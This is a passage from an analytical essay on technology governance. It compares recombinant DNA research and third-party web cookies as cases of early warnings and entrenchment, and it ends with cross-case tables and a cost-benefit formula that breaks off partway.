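The European Environment Agency has collected many such histories in two volumes of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. The first (2001) contains 14 case studies, including CFCs, asbestos and PCBs (toxic industrial chemicals), and the second (2013) adds about 20 more, including leaded petrol. In many cases, somebody gave a credible warning years or decades before governments acted. A British factory inspector described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common form until 1999. The volumes recommend long-term monitoring, attention to early warnings and independence from economic interests, all of which were missing in the case of leaded petrol.

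Critics object that the editors chose cases in which the warnings had proved right. Such a collection can show that governments sometimes ignore good warnings, but not how often warnings prove right. The first volume's editors acknowledged this gap. They invited industry representatives to suggest false alarms but found no suitable example.

In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to fill that gap by examining 88 cases that writers had called false alarms. They concluded that only four were false alarms. The four included the 1976 American vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came and the action against the sweetener saccharin. In many of the other cases, the risk was real or scientists had not settled the question.

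This is useful evidence that critics of precaution have exaggerated their examples. It gives no error rate either, because Hansen and Tickner also started from a list of well-known disputes and counted an alarm as a false positive only if regulation had followed it. Most baseless warnings probably lead to no regulation and are soon forgotten. A fair test would follow every warning that a health agency received in a given year, such as 1922. Until somebody does that, the volumes support the narrower claim that when a warning names a plausible mechanism, as Clark's letter did, paying independent people to keep measuring usually costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.

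## Recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s, some of the biologists learning to splice DNA from different organisms feared that this recombinant DNA could create dangerous new microbes, and in 1974 they asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments. Unlike the critics of leaded petrol, who had warned about a poison that doctors had studied for centuries, the biologists had only a conjecture, and they acted on it before anybody had sold a product or fallen ill.

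### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, that are separate from their chromosomes. A scientist uses an enzyme to cut open a plasmid and to cut up DNA from another organism. The cut ends stick to each other, so a foreign piece can join the loop. The scientist then puts the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the loop every time it divides. The bacteria can then produce large amounts of a foreign gene, and sometimes of the protein it codes for, such as human insulin. Talbot points out in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the foreign piece is usually one gene or less, while the bacterium has thousands of its own.

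In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg's at Stanford, told a class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory about her next experiment. She planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the class, wanted her to stop at once because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and a strain carrying tumour genes might spread among people. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended the work that winter.

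Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Mertz found a much easier way to join DNA in 1972. She used it to combine the virus with a plasmid, then destroyed the combined DNA in a steriliser instead of putting it into bacteria. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco used her method to copy genes for antibiotic resistance, and then frog genes, in *E. coli*. Berg's laboratory lost its lead because of his restraint, but the field did not slow much.

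Boyer described the first of these experiments at a conference in June 1973. The scientists there voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy appointed a committee under Berg.

### A pause with an end

The committee published its answer in July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

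The request was narrow, and the pause was to last only until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The request also called for an international meeting early the next year. That meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with about 150 people from 15 countries.

The Asilomar participants agreed that most of the work should go ahead under safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* gives ignorance as the reason for caution. The participants wanted the strictest standards at the beginning and acknowledged that many hazards might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect". They sorted experiments into four levels of risk and put off a few, such as those with genes from highly dangerous microbes.

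The scientists' most useful idea was biological containment, which means working with bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. A strain that died quickly in ordinary conditions would be safer whatever gene it carried, and the scientists could test for this. They could therefore reduce the risk before anyone knew which genes were dangerous.

### The 1976 guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued its rules on 23 June 1976. They combined four levels of physical containment (P) with three levels of biological containment (EK):

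| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice, as in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air that flows into the laboratory, never out of it |
| P4 | An isolated building or suite, with all work done through gloves in airtight cabinets |
| EK1 | A harmless laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, with approved plasmids or viruses |
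| EK2 | A weakened form of K-12 that laboratory tests show is very unlikely to survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals |

*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists the physical (P) and biological (EK) containment levels required for each type of experiment. Work with random fragments of plant DNA required P2 and EK1, and bird DNA required P3 and EK2. Primate DNA, which was the most likely to carry viruses or genes that could affect people, required either P3 and EK3 or P4 and EK2. Nobody had yet produced an EK3 system, so scientists could study primate genes only in the few P4 laboratories.

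Scientists could use a lower containment level if they provided evidence that the risk was lower. For example, someone who purified a bird gene to 99 per cent and showed that it was harmless could drop one step, from P3 and EK2 to either P2 and EK2 or P3 and EK1.

For the time being, the rules also barred scientists from using DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, copying genes for the most powerful toxins, or releasing any recombinant organism into the environment.

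### Thirty months without a revision

NIH had promised to review the guidelines at least once a year. Donald Fredrickson, then its director, later wrote that they needed revision within six months but stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he blames part of the delay on lawsuits, environmental reviews and rounds of public hearings, but admits that NIH had failed to include any procedure for changing the rules.

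He thought the molecular biologists had consulted too few experts on infection. When such experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, they agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. The rules took another 18 months to reflect that conclusion. Britain had instead chosen minimum rules that a central body would develop case by case.

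The first revision finally set out how to make later ones. Anybody could propose a change, NIH would publish it at least 30 days before its advisory committee met, and the committee would discuss it in public. After that, NIH amended the guidelines about every three months. The main steps, from Talbot and from Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, were:

| Date | What changed |
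|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments; exemptions for the least hazardous; more outsiders on the committees |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many K-12 experiments; many scientists had to notify only a local committee; a voluntary scheme for companies |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for work in other hosts; less paperwork |
| July 1981 | Exemption for most K-12 research, when about 80 per cent of all studies used that strain |
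| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still mandatory for institutions with NIH money; prior review only for certain experiments |

David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed in 1981 to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory.

### Control without knowledge

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson treats recombinant DNA as a case in which people knew very little about the risk but had unusually strong means of control. The risk came from research, and most of the researchers depended on public grants, so NIH could attach conditions to its money without waiting for a new law. The scientists also belonged to a small network whose members knew each other and could argue about the details.

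Timing also helped, because nobody was selling products made with the technique in 1974, so a pause threatened no existing business. Leaded petrol, by contrast, was already on sale when the Surgeon General held his conference.

The voluntary controls did not last long. Fredrickson recalls that by the spring of 1976 the Asilomar agreements were losing their hold on scientists, which was partly why he hurried to issue the guidelines. Binding rules did not always work either. In early 1977 a researcher at UCSF copied the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory kept working with the copies after discovering the breach, but eventually destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

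### Telling success from luck

For the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, called the outcome a "remarkable success story" but also judged that the fears expressed there were greatly overstated. These judgements are in tension, because if there was little danger, the precautions cannot have prevented much. Parson raises the darker possibility that, if scientists really knew as little as they said, their risk assessment was mostly a ritual and going ahead was a gamble that happened to turn out well.

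NIH's later relaxation of the rules partly tests whether strict containment had been preventing accidents with K-12. If it had, some accidents should have followed. Talbot reported in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. If a million of those clones were a random sample, one could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in a million were harmful.

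The experiments done under the guidelines weren't a random sample, because the guidelines had excluded the ones that looked most dangerous. The record is therefore good evidence that ordinary work with E. coli K-12 was safe all along, but only weak evidence about putting toxin genes or pieces of deadly viruses into bacteria. Nobody can tell how much harm the rules prevented by excluding those experiments.

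A precaution can still be reasonable if the danger turns out to be imaginary, provided it doesn't do too much harm. The pause lasted about seven months and covered two types of experiment. The frozen guidelines were more burdensome. Researchers who wanted to copy the natural human insulin gene needed a P4 laboratory, and Walter Gilbert of Harvard took gene-cloning work to a British biological warfare centre. But Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, avoided the problem by building an insulin gene from chemicals, and its bacteria were making human insulin by September 1978. That suggests the restrictions did only modest harm to medicine, at least for the most famous product.

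### What Asilomar left out

Baltimore told the participants on the first day that they would not discuss the genetic engineering of people or military uses. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted to talk about eugenics and who should control research, but did not. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Berg seems to have chosen most of the delegates himself. Matthew Meselson, an expert on bacterial genetics and biological weapons, was not among them.

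Commercial interests were present but mostly hidden. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer had signed the call for a pause, Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. Berg knew about the application, but Yi finds that few other participants did. Stanford later argued that it could use patent licences to enforce safety. Yi doubts that this worked, given the race to clone the insulin gene.

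The narrow agenda probably helped the meeting reach agreement in three and a half days. A separate treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, took effect a month later. In June 1982, the NIH committee considered adding a ban on weapons work to the guidelines and decided that the treaty already covered recombinant DNA. The treaty's text did cover it, but the treaty has no system for checking whether countries comply.

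Private industry was a larger gap, since the guidelines bound only institutions that received federal money. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. NIH offered companies a voluntary scheme, and 51 had registered safety committees by 1983. The guidelines came to bind only a small part of the field, because commercial work soon made up 95 per cent or more of all use of the technique, according to Scheffler (2025) in *Asilomar Goes Underground*.

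Some towns imposed their own limits. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments for several months and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating oil business. The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In February 1977 the city adopted the NIH rules with extra restrictions, including a ban on P4 work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* concludes from such episodes that scientists' self-policing was only a small part of how society came to govern the technique.

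Local rules multiplied while the federal ones loosened, partly because companies had come to value them. Some Californian firms did look for lenient towns. But when the biotechnology firm Biogen chose an American site in 1980, it picked Cambridge, partly to be near Harvard and MIT. The political fight over rules was also finished there, while neighbouring towns might still impose worse ones. Another company, the Genetics Institute, gave up on nearby Somerville, which had no rules, after 200 worried residents came to a meeting. By 2024 some ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own regulations.

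### Dating the case

Scientists settled on the basic technique between 1971 and 1973. Pollack gave his warning in 1971, before anyone had copied a recombinant molecule in bacteria, and the public warning followed in 1973. Safer methods were available soon afterwards. Laboratories already knew how to contain dangerous microbes, and NIH had certified the first weakened strains by January 1977. By a rough estimate, the opportunity to stop or redesign the technique ended in 1980. Companies were investing in factories by then, and within three years thousands of laboratories depended on the technique. Only the controls were reversed, between 1978 and 1982.

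The information problem was real here, because nobody could yet test the mechanism Pollack had warned about, and the best-informed people overestimated the danger. Even so, they controlled the research for several years before they understood it, so control does not always have to wait for knowledge. Their rules came close to what Collingridge called a corrigible decision, since NIH could relax a rule that proved too strict. Nobody could have recalled a harmful microbe once it had spread, which was a good reason to start with strict rules.

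The case provides little evidence about the power problem, because no harm appeared that would have forced people to give up the technique. But biologists' reliance on the K-12 strain of *E. coli* hints that change would have been hard. The 1976 guidelines urged scientists to develop other hosts because *E. coli* lives in people, yet most biologists kept using K-12, which they had studied for decades and knew how to work with. If the Falmouth experts had found K-12 dangerous, most of the field would have had to start again with an organism it knew much less well.

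## Third-party web cookies

A cookie is a short piece of text that a website gives a browser to store and send back on later visits. Netscape introduced cookies in 1994 so that websites such as online shops could remember a visitor from one page to the next. Within two years, engineers had noticed that other companies could use the same feature to follow people from site to site. They warned about the problem early, as biologists had with recombinant DNA. The engineers could publish rules but, unlike the biologists' main funder, could not enforce them.

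### How a cookie follows someone

Browsers and websites communicate through HTTP, a protocol that handles each request without any record of earlier ones. Early sites recognised visitors by hiding information in web addresses or forms, but pressing the Back button could empty a shopping basket. Lou Montulli of Netscape solved this by letting a site attach a label, called a cookie, to its reply. The browser stores the cookie and sends it back with later requests to the same site.

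Many pages also contain images or other parts from other companies' servers, and this makes tracking possible:

1. A person opens a newspaper's page, which contains an advertisement from an advertising network.
2. The browser fetches the advertisement automatically. Its request normally includes the address of the newspaper page.
3. The network sends the advertisement along with a cookie containing a new number, say 4711.
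4. The person later opens a shop's page with an advertisement from the same network. The browser sends back 4711, together with the address of the shop's page.
5. The network now knows that the same browser visited both pages, and it can extend the list whenever the person visits another site that carries its advertisements.

This is a third-party cookie, because the network is not the site the person chose to visit. The network doesn't need to know anyone's name, but if the person buys something and the shop shares their name with the network, the network can attach it to the whole list.

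The design also created a security problem. Browsers traditionally attached a site's cookies to every request to that site, even when another site's page triggered the request. A malicious page could therefore make a visitor's browser send instructions to a site where the visitor was logged in, and that site could hardly tell them from the visitor's own (AI agents that read untrusted text have a related weakness). *Standardizing Security Semantics of Cross-Site Cookies*, a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium, traces several common types of attack to this behaviour.

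### From a beta release to a standard

Netscape first released a browser with cookies in September 1994, though few people knew about the feature. In December 1995 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes technical standards for the internet, set up a small group to agree on one method. David Kristol of Bell Labs led the group, and Montulli joined it. They started from Netscape's design because it was already in wide use.

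At first the group worried about unrelated sites sharing cookies. On a call on 19 December 1995, members agreed that just informing users would not be enough, according to minutes that Hedlund took and later posted (Hedlund, 1997). Later that month they turned to cookies that arrive with images. Koen Holtman, a Dutch participant, worked out that a company could use such cookies to build profiles of people, and persuaded the others that Europeans would object. In its first public draft, in February 1996, the group told browser makers to refuse third-party cookies unless the user had chosen to allow them.

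The group reached this conclusion from the design alone, since advertising networks barely existed. DoubleClick, later a leading network, incorporated in January 1996 and first came up in the group's discussions in June. The networks didn't know about the group either, although anyone could follow the IETF's work.

The text was essentially finished by July 1996, but the IETF took another seven months to approve and publish it, partly because its steering group wanted stricter wording. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997) was published as RFC 2109 in February 1997. It allowed browsers to offer an option to accept third-party cookies only if the option was off by default. The official term for the requests that carried such cookies was "unverifiable transactions". Holtman (1997), who believed he had invented the term, asked browser makers to write "disable third-party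 cookies" in their menus instead.

### The fight over a default

In March 1997 Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick asked the IETF to change the rule. He argued that turning these cookies off by default amounted to a ban, because "99% of the population will see no reason to change the default" (Merriman, 1997). Advertising networks used them to count how many people saw an advertisement, to avoid showing it to the same person too often, and to match it to people's interests. Merriman pointed out that the largest sites could still do all this with their own cookies, but the networks that served smaller sites could not. Hedlund replied the next day that DoubleClick had "formed a business model around a loophole" that the group had set out to close.

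Merriman's figure was a guess, but both sides accepted his point that whoever set the default would decide for nearly everybody. WebSideStory, a web analytics company, reported in 2001 that users had rejected fewer than 1 per cent of cookies in over a billion page views. This doesn't mean users were happy to be tracked, because many had never heard of cookies, and refusing all of them made shopping sites hard to use. If the default had been off, users' tendency to keep the default would have protected their privacy.

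The rule would have stopped networks from using third-party cookies to choose advertisements, though they could still have shown them. But IETF standards are voluntary, and both Netscape and Microsoft left third-party cookies on by default, although Netscape added a setting for refusing them. Kristol thought the companies left them on for commercial reasons. Both were giving their browsers away to win market share while selling server software to the businesses that ran websites. Those businesses wanted income from advertising, and most networks wanted to target it. The people being tracked paid nothing for their browsers, so they had little influence.

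RFC 2109 also had a technical fault that helped keep the group at work for another three and a half years. The standard added new fields to Netscape's cookies. Netscape's browser treated the first field as the cookie's content even when it didn't recognise the others, but Microsoft's used the last unfamiliar field and sent back the wrong information. Microsoft had 20 to 30 per cent of the market by then, so the group had to design a separate kind of cookie that older browsers would ignore. Websites had little reason to send the new kind until most browsers could read it, which left browser makers with little reason to support it.

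Meanwhile the argument about the default continued. One proposal was a "certified cookie", with an independent auditor vouching for how the sender used the information. By August 1997 people were repeating the same arguments. Kristol removed the privacy rules, got agreement on everything else by February 1998, then put the rules back, and nobody objected. The steering group held up the document for two more years because it wanted stronger guidance on privacy.

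Kristol and Montulli (2000) kept the title and the default-off rule in the revised standard, which the IETF published that October. The major browser makers largely ignored the standard. Kristol (2024) recalled that the group had rejected a "clean slate" design because even in 2000 there was too much software to replace.

By then the danger was no longer hypothetical. When people asked Kristol in 1997 whether he knew of any actual privacy violations, he had to say no. In January 2000 DoubleClick's merger with Abacus Direct, a marketing database company, led to a federal investigation after it emerged that DoubleClick had compiled profiles of 100,000 people without their knowledge and intended to sell them.

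### Consent banners and browser blocking

The European Union placed requirements on websites but did not change browsers' default cookie settings. Its 2002 ePrivacy Directive required sites to tell visitors about cookies and let them refuse, and a 2009 amendment required consent for most uses. Many sites responded with consent banners, so visitors have to make much the same choice on one site after another, using a menu designed by a company that often earns more if they agree.

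Apple's Safari began blocking all third-party cookies in 2020. Mozilla's Firefox started blocking cookies from known trackers by default in 2019, and in 2022 it began to keep a separate store of cookies for each site a person visits. With separate stores, the network in the example would get 4711 back at the newspaper but a different number at the shop, so it could not connect the two visits. Embedded services that only need to remember a visitor within one site still work. *Explaining CHIPS* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Chrome also has separate stores, but only for cookies whose companies opt in.

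Neither Apple nor Mozilla had much to lose from blocking this kind of tracking. Apple earns most of its money from devices and services. Mozilla does depend on advertising, because most of its income comes from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. But search advertising relies mainly on what people type, and much less on which other sites they have visited.

Blocking has not ended tracking across sites. In 1996 Benjamin Franz, a participant on the IETF's mailing list, warned that if the standard closed off open ways of sharing cookies, websites would find hidden ones. Some trackers now use an address that a website gives them under its own name, so their cookies look like the site's own. Safari limits some of these cookies to seven days. According to Rijo's *Safari 27.2 drops a mistaken 7-day cap* (2026), the limit also affected ordinary sites by mistake, and Apple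 has only now fixed the error.

### Google's plan and the competition regulator

Google makes Chrome, the most widely used browser, and runs a very large advertising business. Clifford Chance's *The cookie doesn't crumble after all* (2025) dates Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome to 2019. Google intended to replace them with a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox, one of which ran ad auctions on the user's device.

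The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, opened an investigation in January 2021 after complaints. Its main worry was that Google would stop its rivals from tracking people while keeping that ability for itself (CMA, 2025). Merriman had made a similar argument about large websites in 1997. In February 2022 the CMA accepted binding commitments from Google, including a pledge to restrict third-party cookies only with the regulator's approval (IAPP, *UK competition regulator, Google settle on Privacy Sandbox commitments*, 2022).

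In July 2024 Google gave up on removing the cookies and said it would instead ask each Chrome user to choose. AdExchanger's *The CMA Wants Updated Privacy Sandbox Commitments From Google By Next Month* reported that Britain's privacy regulator said it was "disappointed". In April 2025 Google dropped the plan to ask users as well. That October it announced it would retire most of the main replacement tools, and the CMA released Google from its commitments.

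All fifteen organisations that responded to the CMA's consultation opposed the release, and several feared that Google would restrict the cookies later without supervision. The CMA answered that Google had no such plan and said it could open a new investigation if that changed. A co-founder of Movement for an Open Web, the group behind the original complaint, called the outcome "a victory for the Open Web" in MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*.

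CMA supervision and a weak replacement plausibly explain why Google kept the cookies. The CMA never ordered Google to keep them, but its supervision meant that Google needed a replacement that also worked for its rivals, and the new tools were not good enough. In tests, publishers earned materially less with them than with cookies, and fewer than 20 per cent of sites had adopted the auction tool by 2025. Google's advertising business is a weaker explanation, because the CMA had feared that removing cookies would help Google, whose competitors depended on them more. The CMA's decision does not establish Google's own reasons.

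In 1996, hardly anyone would have lost money if browsers had refused third-party cookies. By 2021, publishers and Google's smaller rivals relied on them, so blocking them to protect people's privacy could harm competition. Some sign-in systems and embedded services also depended on them.

Chrome still accepts third-party cookies by default in late 2026. People who don't want them have to find the setting to block them, as InternetUA's *У Chrome можна вимкнути активність у вебі та блокувати сторонні cookie* (2026) explained in October. The IETF is still revising its cookie standard. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), a November draft, cites the warning in RFC 2109 and recommends that browsers restrict third-party cookies as far as compatibility allows, which is weaker than the 1997 rule. The editors, who work for Google and Apple, consider it too early to agree on a method.

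Google has changed a different default in Chrome, which now leaves cookies out of most requests that come from other sites unless the company that set the cookie marks it as an exception. This protects many websites from the attacks that W3C describes, because their developers don't have to do anything. But a default has much less effect on companies that know about it and profit from overriding it. The change does little against tracking, because an advertising network can add the mark.

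### The shortest window

Netscape made the design choice in September 1994. The warning came about seventeen months later, in the February 1996 draft. It described the mechanism, which anyone who understood browsers could check, although nobody had yet seen the harm. An alternative was immediately available, because browsers could refuse third-party cookies and still show advertisements.

The window closed around the beginning of 1997. When Kristol's group started work, Netscape dominated the market and could almost have settled the matter alone. By the time the IETF published the standard, Microsoft was a serious competitor and advertising networks had built businesses on the cookies. This dating relies heavily on Kristol's recollections, and a count of the websites using advertising networks would be better evidence. By this dating, the window lasted about two and a half years, the shortest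 of the seven cases. The next shortest window, for light-water reactors, lasted from 1963 until at least 1967.

The window for action never closed for individual browsers, since Apple and Mozilla each changed their own without waiting for anyone else. Changing the web as a whole would also have required websites and advertisers to change, and Google's attempt shows how much resistance that could provoke. The reversal that began in 2019 is still partial.

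Third-party cookies are strong evidence against the information problem, because engineers understood the defect before most of the companies that would profit from it had started. The IETF lost seven months between finishing the text of its standard and publishing it, but the standard would still have been voluntary if published sooner. Changing the default was technically easy, but the power problem was real because Netscape and Microsoft controlled the default and earned more by leaving it alone. It is less clear that the result is a remediable inefficiency, as leaded petrol was, because nobody has shown that the gain in privacy from blocking these cookies would be worth more than the income publishers would lose.

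## When intervention became hard, and why

In five of the seven cases, somebody warned about the design before it became hard to change. The exceptions are CFCs and light-water reactors. For more than forty years, nobody suspected that CFCs affected ozone. Reactor makers recognised the danger of accidents early, but buyers learned the cost too late.

| Case | Warning date | Closing date | What closed the window | Who could have acted | What later reopened it |
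|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 1893, weakly | Mid-1890s | Typists' training | Typewriter makers and typing schools | Software lets anyone switch, but few do |
| North American railway gauge | January 1832 | 1850s | Connected lines with many owners | State legislatures or a few large companies | Long-distance trade, leases and a cartel, 1866–1886 |
| Light-water reactors | 1956–1957 for accidents; after 1969 for cost | 1967–1969 | Orders for dozens of large plants | Utilities and the Atomic Energy Commission | Permits for other designs in 2026, for new plants only |
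| Leaded petrol | October 1922 | About 1930 | Profits, and company control of the research | Cities, states and Congress | Catalytic converters and new law in the 1970s |
| CFCs | June 1974 | By the 1960s for refrigeration; perhaps never for spray cans | Equipment that depended on the chemicals | A few producers, and governments | The ozone hole, substitutes and a treaty, 1985–1987 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971 privately; 1973 publicly | About 1980 | Factories and thousands of laboratories | Researchers and NIH | No reversal; NIH relaxed its controls, 1978–1982 |
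| Third-party cookies | February 1996 | Around the start of 1997 | Advertising income and competition between browsers | Netscape, later with Microsoft | Browser makers with little to lose, from 2019 |

### How the cases fit the dilemma

Light-water reactors come closest to fitting the full dilemma, though only on cost. Britain's coal wagons, which are not among the seven cases, fit about as well.

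With railway gauge, leaded petrol and third-party cookies, somebody had described the mechanism of harm while change was still easy, so these cases don't fit the Collingridge dilemma's claim that harms are hard to foresee early. They differ on its other claim, that change is hard once a technology is entrenched. The southern railways converted their gauge cheaply once they had agreed to, but lead stayed in petrol for half a century and Chrome still accepts third-party cookies by default.

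The CFC case departs from the Collingridge dilemma mainly on the claim that a technology is hard to control once it is established. The harm was unknown at first, as the dilemma predicts, but industrial countries ended production 22 years after the warning, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans after only four.

QWERTY is a poor test of both halves of the Collingridge dilemma, because nobody has shown that switching to another keyboard layout would have been worthwhile. Recombinant DNA fits the knowledge problem, since its risks were hard to foresee early on, but biologists controlled the research anyway. The case did not test the power problem, which is that a technology becomes hard to control once it is entrenched.

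Ignorance therefore explains fewer of the bad outcomes than the way people cite the dilemma suggests. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* repeats a similar finding from the first volume of *Late Lessons*, that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. But the editors chose histories in which a warning existed, so ignorance was unlikely to appear to be the main fault.

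### What closed the window

Sunk capital, such as a half-built reactor, is the obstacle Collingridge had most in mind. This obstacle weakens as equipment ages, because owners eventually have to replace it.

Trained users are harder to compensate, because a typist's practice or a biologist's years of work with one strain of *E. coli* don't appear in any company's accounts.

Users can escape a shared standard by switching together, as the southern railways did, though this is harder to arrange when ownership is split. A single owner can also be slow. The Great Western Railway's gauge had become a public scandal by 1845, but the company did not finish removing it until 1892.

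Concentrated profits can close the window for intervention even when there is hardly any technical obstacle. General Motors hoped to earn 3 cents on each gallon of leaded petrol, while the people who breathed the lead were numerous and unorganised. Profits also closed the window fastest, since third-party cookies had the shortest window of the seven cases although nobody had invested much in them.

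Old laws and regulations also entrenched designs. British railways had to compensate the owners of antiquated coal wagons, and American regulators based their reactor rules on light-water designs.

Collingridge's four marks of inflexibility (lead time, unit size, capital intensity and special infrastructure) mostly indicate sunk capital. Someone who applied them to leaded petrol in 1923 or to cookies in 1994 would probably have judged both easy to change. It would have been more useful to ask who would lose money from a change and who would have to agree to it.

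### What reopened it

A cheap substitute was the deciding factor in replacing CFCs in spray cans. Leaded petrol also had partial substitutes from the start, but GM had no reason to sell them. Having few decision-makers also helped with CFCs, but three Australian governments took more than a century to connect their capitals with a single rail gauge.

Visible disasters had mixed results. The deaths at the Bayway plant interrupted sales of leaded petrol only briefly. Three Mile Island led to stricter rules for light-water reactors rather than a different type of reactor. The ozone hole helped produce a treaty at a time when the largest CFC producer was ready to accept limits.

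Changes of ownership or law often came just before a reversal. GM had sold its stake in the lead additive before it proposed catalytic converters, and Britain's small coal wagons disappeared soon after nationalisation.

In most of the reversals, someone with the power to decide stood to gain from the change or no longer stood to lose from it. That was true of the southern railways, DuPont, GM by 1970, Apple and Mozilla. This is a pattern found after the fact in a handful of cases, but it would explain why a substitute or a disaster was only sometimes enough to bring about a reversal.

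### Parson's six types of risk

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson asks separately how much people know about a risk and how well they can control it. He describes three types of risk that industrial democracies have managed well and three that they have managed badly:

| Type of risk | Record | Parson's reason | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar way of causing harm | Good | Scientists can already trace the pollutant or material | Exhaust gases, industrial waste |
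| Complex systems with precaution built in | Good | Knowledge is poor, but a few competent operators can add layers of protection | Nuclear power, civil aviation |
| Scientific research | Good, or lucky | Knowledge is very poor, but funders can set conditions or pause the work | Recombinant DNA, altered flu viruses, particle colliders |
| Newly discovered way of causing harm | Poor | Scientists disagree at first, and an industry already depends on the product | Smog, acid rain, CFCs |
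| Harm that depends on how people respond | Poor | Nobody can predict the uses, and controls have to reach many users | Smartphones and driving, genetic enhancement of children |
| Weakly defined technologies | Poor | One name covers many activities with different risks | Artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, synthetic biology |

Parson worries that when a technology is weakly defined, people argue about the name. A law that targets the name may restrict harmless activities and miss dangerous ones, and researchers can get around it with small technical changes, as they did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. He was writing around 2016, before general-purpose chatbots. His objection applies much more to rules for AI as a whole than to a rule about a specific design choice.

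Two of the seven cases fit the classification badly. Doctors had known about lead poisoning for centuries, so leaded petrol should have been fairly easy to manage. CFCs harmed people through a newly discovered mechanism, so they should have been hard. Parson allows that advocates of control often lose "the first round or two" even in the easy cases, but that doesn't account for a fifty-year delay over leaded petrol. The delay was partly because the harm to children from low doses of lead was discovered later. The companies' control over the research was probably more important, and none of the six types covers that.

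### What seven famous cases can establish

Choosing famous cases probably exaggerates the power problem, because it leaves out designs that people corrected early. It also makes early warnings look more reliable than they were. Recombinant DNA is the only one of the seven cases where the warning clearly overstated the danger.

The closing dates are also hindsight judgements, and some of the results depend on them. The warning about cookies came about a year before the window closed, and the weak warning about QWERTY perhaps two years before. If both windows closed two or three years earlier than that, only three of the seven warnings came in time. The results for railway gauge and leaded petrol depend less on the exact closing dates, because those warnings came about twenty and about seven years before them.

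The seven cases are not a random sample, so they don't provide a base rate for timely warnings. Even if they were, five timely warnings out of seven would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30 to 96 per cent.

According to Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the sociologist Allan Mazur followed up 31 health warnings about technology that had caused public controversy in the United States between 1948 and 1971. He judged 18 of them valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings were more often right if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agency or a citizens' group. The amount of publicity made no difference. By this standard, Molina and Rowland's paper on CFCs looked likely to be right. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA came from eminent scientists but reported no finding of harm.

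Mazur found that 42 per cent of warnings were mistaken. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume of *Late Lessons*, found only 4 false alarms in 88 cases, although many of those cases came from Mazur. The gap is largely due to different definitions. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if there was at least "high confidence" that the activity was harmless, which ruled out the third or so of their cases in which the science was still unsettled.

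Neither figure applies directly to a new technology. Mazur's cases had already become controversies, which probably removed many of the weakest warnings.

### When early action pays

A simple calculation shows how likely a harm has to be before early action is worth its cost. Suppose that early action costs c and prevents the harm completely. If nobody acts and the harm is real, society suffers interim damage D before anyone responds. There is then a chance q that somebody repairs the problem at a cost of K, and a chance of 1 − q that nobody ever does, in which case the loss is L. If p is the chance that the harm is real, early action pays when

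p > c / [D + qK + (1 − q)L]

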